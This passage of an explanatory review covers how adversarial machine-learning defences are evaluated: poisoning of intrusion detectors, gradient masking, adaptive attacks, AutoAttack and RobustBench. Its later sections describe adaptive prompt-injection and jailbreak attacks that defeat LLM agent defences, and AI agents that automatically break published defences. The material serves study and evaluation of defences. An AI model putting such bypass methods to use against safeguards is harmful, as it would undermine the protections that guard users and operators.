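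They didn't build any such packets, though, and a server would receive gibberish. A signature-based filter would probably miss the shuffled packets, since the signature's bytes are no longer together, but a check that drops malformed web requests before training would catch them. An attacker might get around the check by keeping a valid request at the front and shuffling the rest. Shuffling would also fail against the version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes, because it breaks up the pairs. The attack is therefore realistic against an operator who trains on raw traffic with these features, but unproven against a more careful operator.

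The experiment used the same 205 intrusions to supply the features of the injected packets and to serve as the test set. The training data could therefore contain exact copies of each test intrusion. This fits a scenario in which the attacker has already decided every detail of the intrusion, including its byte counts. A real intruder might change the intrusion before carrying it out, for example to include a different address.

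With exact copies, the squared distance is 0 and k is 1 for any γ. If the final intrusion were at a squared distance of 10 from its copy, k would be about 0.007 with γ = 0.5 and about 0.90 with γ = 0.01. The copies would then help the intruder very little at the first setting and nearly as much as exact copies do at the second. So the collapse at γ = 0.5, which is the main reason for choosing the other setting, may be partly due to the reuse of the same 205 samples. Injecting copies of some samples and testing on the others would show how much.

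The small number of intrusions also makes the result at low contamination rather uneven. At 1%, the sampling algorithm adds about 200 attack packets, picked at random with replacement from the 205 intrusions. On average, these would include only about 130 different intrusions, leaving about 75 with no copy in the training data.

The favourable result for γ = 0.01 needs a qualification too. Biggio and colleagues also fixed ν, the maximum share of training packets that the detector may leave outside its boundary, at 0.01. If the attacker supplies 30% of the training data, about 8,600 of the 28,600 or so training packets are the attacker's, and the detector can leave at most 286 packets outside. It must therefore treat nearly all of the attacker's packets as normal, and the test intrusions are identical to them.

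With γ = 0.01, the detector still ranks intrusions below normal traffic, but an operator who kept the threshold learned from the contaminated traffic would miss almost every intrusion. The security evaluation curve doesn't show this because AUC10% measures how well the detector ranks traffic, as if the operator could choose the threshold afterwards. The recommended setting helps only if the operator has some traffic known to be clean and sets the threshold on that.

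### Whether attackers look for the best attack

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that attackers in practice search for the best attack. The 2014 procedure assumes that they do. Researchers often simulate attacks by computing the gradient, which measures how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each feature. For a filter that adds up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights, so the spammer in the 2014 experiment follows the gradient by changing the heaviest words first.

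The academics and people from industry who wrote the paper could not identify a single real attacker who worked this way, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Apruzzese and colleagues' published evidence includes 100 phishing pages that they describe as evasive, and an analysis of entries to a 2021 contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past detectors.

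The objection is especially strong for intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why such attacks are impractical there. Outsiders can't see the detector's gradients, they can't get responses to queries, and the features are so closely related that an attacker can't freely change one without changing others. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, and most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

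Not finding such attackers is only moderate evidence that they don't exist, because operators see the altered email or packet but seldom learn how the attacker chose the changes. A spammer who worked out the filter's weights could send the same message as one who guessed well.

Attackers can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) simulated an attack that uses gradients to pick promising places in a file, then tries several changes there and keeps the best. It accepts that real attackers may not do this, but suggests that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Lowd and Meek's spammer had done something similar with test messages, and usually came close to the best possible disguise. The gradient mainly saves the attacker some trials. Random trials work against spam filters and against malware scanners that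 attackers can run themselves. They work less well against a network intrusion detector that gives outsiders no verdict, although Fogla and colleagues' attacker got past PAYL without seeing its verdicts, by copying its profile from observed traffic.

The criticism also applies to some of the three 2014 experiments more than others. The spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter, but the impostor with a copied finger computes nothing and doesn't know how the system combines its scores. The attacker who shuffles packets knows only that the detector counts bytes and trains on a single class. These last two attacks are already simple tricks, and the doubts about their realism concern the sensors and packets.

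*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* regards evasion as even less practical against detectors that keep changing. The shuffled packets target this kind of detector because it has to keep collecting new traffic to learn from.

A filter that catches spam after the best 30 changes a spammer could make will also catch it after 30 careless ones. A failure is harder to act on, because the designer may spend money fixing a weakness that nobody would have found and lose accuracy by doing so, as with the extended likelihood ratio rule. One remedy is to plot a second curve for a low-effort attack, using real attack samples where they exist, such as phishing pages that got past a detector.

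### Attacks that go around the classifier

Some real attacks keep malicious content away from the classifier instead of trying to fool it. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes phishing campaigns that use cloaking. The site shows the phishing page to real victims but sends harmless content to automated scanners or blocks them, so the classifier may correctly judge everything it receives.

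A designer could simulate cloaking in the 2014 procedure by using harmless pages as the attack samples for the malicious class. Every classifier would then do badly, because it would flag the disguised sites only as often as it flags legitimate ones. The simulation would be accurate, but no choice of model or features would improve the result. Fixing the problem requires changing how the scanner fetches pages, which the procedure doesn't test.

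Roli and colleagues also note that an attacker of a complex system may exploit a trivial flaw in a component that involves no learning, such as an error in the code that reads a file before the classifier sees it. The spam experiment starts from feature lists produced after this step, so altering them can't reveal such a flaw. The biometric experiment starts from scores produced after the sensor and any liveness check. Leaving out these steps makes the system look weaker than it is, since a check might have stopped the fake. With spam or malware, leaving out the earlier steps may make the system look stronger than it is.

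Feature-space tests also don't measure an attack's effect on people. A phishing page that gets past a detector is useless to the attacker if visitors recognise it as a fake. Some detectors look for pages that visually resemble those of well-known brands, so a page that evades them by looking less like the brand may also convince fewer people. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* by showing users phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Counting changed features cannot replace such a study, which directly checks the plausibility that Pierazzi and colleagues ask for.

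### Depending on the data

The 2014 results, like ordinary accuracy figures, hold only for the data used to produce them. A designer can partly overcome this by collecting data from the system in question. But simulated attacks are built from malicious samples, which are usually scarce. The intrusion experiment had 1.7 million normal packets available but only 205 intrusions, all of which exploited web traffic. More normal traffic would have made the estimate of the false positive rate more precise, but it would not have provided information about other kinds of intrusion.

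The samples were also several years old when the experiments appeared in 2014, with web traffic from 2006 and spam from 2007. The curves show how the classifiers would have held up against an attacker who started from those messages and intrusions. A designer today would have to start from current ones, and the models might rank differently.

A small number of real attack samples can calibrate a much larger simulation. The 2016 study by Biggio and colleagues estimates the average fake strength from the average scores of the fakes, ordinary impostors, and genuine users.

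average α = (mean fake score − mean impostor score) / (mean genuine score − mean impostor score)

Suppose genuine users score 0.8 on average on a fingerprint reader, impostors score 0.2, and fifty fake gelatine fingers score 0.35. The average strength of the fakes is then (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25, where a perfect replica would have a strength of 1. The designer can simulate thousands of fakes of that strength against every fusion rule under consideration, then raise the strength to see how much better the fakes would have to be before the system failed.

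The same idea would suit spam filters, although the 2014 experiment didn't include it. After the simulation alters the word lists, the designer could write out fifty of the resulting emails in full and ask people whether they still make sense. If most stop making sense after 20 changes, the part of the curve beyond that point describes messages that spammers would have no reason to send.

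## Whether a general procedure can find the strongest attacks

A simulated attack can fail because the classifier is secure or because the attack was weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. For linear spam filters, the tester can rule out a weak attack by working out the best one exactly. For most other classifiers, including neural networks, the tester has to search for a good attack and may miss the best one. Biggio and colleagues' procedure calls for the best strategy that the scenario allows, but it includes no method that is sure to find it.

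Most of the evidence about how often testers miss the strongest attack comes from image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, such as training the classifier differently or cleaning up the image before classifying it. They usually measure a defence by its accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one within a stated limit. A common limit lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

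If the attack misses a change that would have fooled the classifier, the image counts as correctly classified, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Some defences weaken the usual attacks without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose a classifier rounds its score to the nearest whole number. A search program nudges each pixel very slightly to see which changes lower the score, finds that none do, and stops. The classifier seems to resist the attack perfectly, although slightly larger changes would have fooled it. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient that the search relies on.

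### Adaptive attacks

A defence can seem strong only because the attack used to test it was weak, so researchers design attacks for the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the attack scenario.

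Ad hoc and adaptive attacks are both tailored to one classifier, but the tester judges an adaptive attack against a stated scenario. Stating the scenario lets the developers make a claim that others can refute, namely that their defence withstands every attack the scenario allows. If somebody later finds a stronger attack within the same scenario, the claim was wrong.

A test can be both ad hoc and adaptive. Fogla and colleagues disguised an intrusion in a way that suited PAYL and few other detectors, and stated what the attacker knew and could do. Wittel and Wu's test was ad hoc but not adaptive, since they used the same padding against both of their spam filters.

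"Adaptive" can also mean that an attack improves through repeated attempts. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, therefore separates "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know how the defence works, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who revise the attack after each query. The spammer in Biggio and colleagues' 2014 experiment knew every weight in the classifier and needed no queries, whereas Graham-Cumming's spammer learned from thousands of test messages without having to know how the filter worked.

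### Retests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues retested the defences from all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed security against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier but offered no mathematical proof. One of the nine only proposed a way of detecting attacks. The team tested each defence in the scenario stated in its paper, so a successful attack would contradict the paper's own claim.

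Seven of the nine defences relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks got past six of these completely and one partly. The table gives accuracy under attack for the defences whose reported and retested figures are directly comparable.

| What the defence does | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Recodes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus training on attack samples | 80% | 30% |
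| Cleans up the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the developers used different images and limits.

The two defences that held up both use adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attack samples. One of them still labelled 47% of the images correctly. The recoding defence scored only 30% when its developers combined it with adversarial training, so the recoding had made the classifier easier to fool. They had trained the classifier on a weak attack, which left it unprepared for a stronger one.

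The developers of the recoding defence reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge, but 67% against attack samples made for a different classifier. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the higher first figure was a sign that the full-knowledge test had missed stronger attacks. The developers of the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack that allowed for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of this kind, and accuracy fell to zero.

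Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and got past every one. Under these attacks, most were no more accurate than a baseline classifier. The developers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

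Developers had already tested almost all of these defences with attacks they considered adaptive, but they had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper, guessed what its test might have missed, studied the code, tried the simplest attack that might work, and revised it after each attempt. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

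Only two of the 22 defences in these retests kept the accuracy that their developers had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen, so that group isn't a random sample, but Athalye and colleagues covered every defence of the relevant kind at one conference. Both groups of retests show that the original tests were inadequate, but as Tramèr and colleagues point out, the ideas behind the defences could still be useful.

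### A new attack for every defence

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that every defence needs an attack designed for it. A defence works only if no attack in its scenario succeeds, so its developers must try as hard as they can to defeat it. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defences. They consider testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum, and passing that test is no sign that the defence will withstand other attackers.

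They also list ways to catch a weak attack:

- With no limit on the changes, the attack should fool the classifier on every image.
- A looser limit should make the attack succeed more often.
- Doubling the number of search steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- An attack that uses full knowledge should do better than random changes, and better than an attack that sees only the classifier's answers.

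Failing one of these checks is good evidence that the attack is weak, but passing them all doesn't show that it is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that their full checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defences they knew of failed at least one.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, applied similar standards to DEEPSEC, a platform other researchers had built to compare attacks and defences uniformly. DEEPSEC made its attack samples on an undefended classifier and replayed them against each defence, so none of the attacks took the defence into account. Some of the attacks also contained errors. One succeeded 30.4% of the time on the platform, but 66% when Carlini reimplemented it and ran it on the same classifier.

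DEEPSEC also scored each defence by its average accuracy over many attacks. If nine attacks fail completely and a tenth always succeeds, the average accuracy is 90%, but a real attacker would use the tenth. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image separately:

accuracy under attack = mean over images x of (minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)))

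Here a(x) is the image after attack a, and f is 1 if the classifier labels that image correctly and 0 if not. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another attack fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 0%.

Another comparison went wrong because the platform tested attacks on different numbers of images. A weak attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time against one defence and a stronger attack only 16.3%. But the platform had tried the weak attack on 134 images and the stronger one on 1,000, so the weak attack had succeeded on about 52 images and the stronger one on 163.

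Designing a new attack for each defence makes results hard to compare. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and reduces its accuracy to 40%, and a student spends an afternoon attacking another and reduces its accuracy to 50%, we can't tell from these results which defence is better. The work is also slow. Carlini and colleagues mention that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing the defences as testing them.

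### The same attacks for every defence

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow such guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They designed AutoAttack to work without adjustment by running four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and one uses only the classifier's scores, so gradient masking that defeats the first three may not defeat the fourth. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

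AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 classifiers from recent papers, not counting defences that use randomness. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack found an accuracy 0.03 points higher than an attack that used far more computation did.

Testing defences in the same way also changed which ones looked best. One defence had 66.9% accuracy under attack in its developers' tests, about 20 points more than the 47.04% reported for a well-known version of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 26.93%, about 17 points less than the 44.04% for that version of adversarial training.

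Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public ranking around it in *RobustBench*. Every entry is tested on the same images, under the same limits, against an attacker who knows the classifier completely. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark.

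A fixed test is reliable only for defences similar to those its designers had in mind. RobustBench excludes classifiers without usable gradients, classifiers that make random choices, and classifiers that run a search while classifying, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that worked well on all of these. Even among the permitted defences, AutoAttack can miss many successful attacks. For one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues retested, the developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran the score-based attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

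They had reason to look again because the score-based attack had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, although gradients should give an attacker an advantage. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever that gap exceeds 0.2 points.

A fixed suite also can't show how much it has missed. *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli co-wrote, tries to measure this. Its method starts from a large pool of attacks and records the smallest change that any of them needs to fool the classifier on each image. These results give a security evaluation curve for the whole pool. A smaller suite then gets a score for how close its own curve comes:

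score = (R − A) / (R − A*)

A is the area under the suite's curve, and A* is the area under the pool's curve. R is the area under a flat line at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, drawn up to the limit at which the pool fools the classifier on every image. If R is 9, A is 4 and A* is 3, the score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A tester can also choose how many queries (passes through the classifier) to use, and more queries give a tighter estimate. On 13 defences that had not been used to build the suites, and with changes measured by Euclidean length, a suite with 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. But a score of 1 means only that no attack in the pool does better, and a defence with an unusual design might need an attack outside the pool.

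### Proving that no attack exists

A proof can sometimes settle the question for an individual input. In the four-word spam filter from the earlier example, one change can lower a score by at most 2.0, the largest weight. The example spam scores 2.5, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0 or more, so no single change can get it through, whatever the spammer knows. With two changes the limit is 4.0, which is more than 2.5, so the proof no longer works.

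The same calculation can be too conservative. If the filter's bias were 0.4 instead of −1, the spam would score 3.9. The best two changes lower the score by 3.8, so the filter would still catch the message, but the bound of 4.0 is too loose to prove it.

Unlike Laskov and Kloft's bound, which relied on a model of the traffic, these proofs cover particular test inputs. A classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack within the limit is at least the share of test images with a proof and at most its accuracy under a simulated attack. Croce and Hein report a classifier of handwritten digits for which these two figures are close. Proofs guarantee an accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so a better attack could fool the classifier on at most another 0.64% of the images.

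Such close agreement was unusual. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were possible. But they wrote in 2019 that most proof methods worked only on classifiers designed for them, and that the best defences without proofs often seemed far more robust than those with proofs. They also pointed out that a proof about a set of test images does not guarantee anything about other images. Croce and colleagues left proved bounds out of RobustBench because these often greatly understate a classifier's robustness.

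A proof that a classifier withstands changes up to a certain size does not cover larger changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack whose changes exceeded the proved limit but were still hard to see. The attack caused the defence to issue a false guarantee for the altered image.

### A standard scenario with any attack

People who want a new attack for every defence and people who want a standard test disagree less than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues object to using one attack on several defences, but they can have no objection to several defences sharing one scenario, since they only insist that an attacker keep to the scenario the defence claims to handle. A benchmark could therefore fix the images, the limit and the attacker's knowledge, and accept any attack that obeys these rules.

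An earlier website, RobustML, collected developers' claims and outside tests but ran no attacks itself. Croce and colleagues found that the outside tests came in too rarely to give a full picture. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack on every entry and invites others to find stronger attacks. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each entry.

This reconciles the two positions fairly well, but some classifiers have still been attacked more than others. Many researchers had attacked the well-known adversarial training classifier, and by the time of the RobustBench paper the best and second-best attacks on it differed by only 0.03 points. Its robust accuracy figure is therefore unlikely to fall much further. A new entry may have been tested only with AutoAttack, so its figure could still drop sharply. A ranking that includes both should also show how many people have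 tried to attack each one.

The 2014 procedure would work with the same arrangement. Spam researchers could agree to use one mail collection, limit the number of changed words and assume the spammer knows the filter, then let anyone submit a better way of altering the messages.

### Fixed lists of attacks on language models

Language models face attacks from users who want forbidden content and from outsiders who hide instructions in the material a model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues criticised developers for repeating old mistakes. Many had tested their defences only on a fixed set of attacks known to work against earlier models, or on a general search program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in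 their original evaluations.

They followed each defence's original evaluation because no common one existed, and they warn that their figures don't show which defence is best. Agreeing on a scenario is also harder for language models than for images, because there is no obvious equivalent of a limit of 8 on each colour value. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problems researchers now study with language models are less clearly defined than the older ones.

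*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) still use fixed tests, which assume an attacker who never changes strategy. Most also omit the false positive rate. According to the survey, a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

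### Automating the adaptation

Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks may stop being true. They read each defence's paper and code, guessed how to break it, tried the guess and revised it, which AI agents can also do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research code and 24 from a teaching course. They gave each agent the paper and the code, and checked whether the images it produced fooled the classifier.

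In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent on the research code succeeded 21% of the time. In a later version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures probably understate what they could do now. Published defences seldom get a second test because their code is often hard to run. The researchers started with 211 suitable papers that had public code and could get only 46 to run.

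Several 2026 studies use the same scenario and search method for every defence, but let the search produce a different attack for each. In *APEX* (2026), the tasks and the attacker's goals stay the same, and a program refines each attack using feedback from one defence. The evaluators then freeze that attack and use it only against that defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows ten rounds of queries per attack and doesn't let the attacker use anything learned from one defence against the next.

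Running a common search method against each defence is much better than replaying attacks made for an undefended system, as DEEPSEC did. But the method may suit some defences better than others, so it doesn't fully replace a person who studies the defence. It also usually assumes that the attacker knows less about the system. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of this type, notes that tests in which the attacker sees inside the model can't be extended to proprietary systems.

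Comparisons between defences can also mislead when only one of them faces a tailored attack. *RATION* (2026) tested its own defence with tailored attacks and rival defences with attacks from an existing benchmark. The paper acknowledges that this may understate how vulnerable the rivals are. Such an error would make its own defence look worse by comparison, which is preferable to an error in its favour.

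### Reporting how hard the attacker tried

Since nobody can be sure of having found the strongest attack, readers need to know how thorough the search was. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, warns that reported robustness can depend as much on the details of the test as on the classifier. It publishes standard settings for preparing the videos, limiting how much an attack can change them, and counting successful attacks.

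*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys ways of protecting images by altering them before publication, for example so that face recognition fails on them. The five research communities it covers describe their results in incompatible terms, so it grades every method on three scales: how much access to the target system the developers assumed, how mature the evidence is, and what the protection has survived. The third scale has three levels: a fixed test, routine changes such as compression, and an opponent who knows about the protection and tries to remove it. The survey finds that claims of protection most often fail at the last level.

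*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions instead of the text it reads. The attacker knows the rules the defence enforces. The tester reports how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the checks slow it down. The protocol also fixes in advance what each outcome would mean, so that a tester can't reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

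The number of attempts matters too. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, first allowed 200 queries for each attack, and fewer than 10% succeeded. It then raised the limit to 500 on one of its two models. Attacks improved noticeably against the older defences but not against the new one. This is better evidence than a single failed attack, because the search is less likely to have failed for lack of queries. But all 500 queries came from the same search method, which the defence's developers had chosen.
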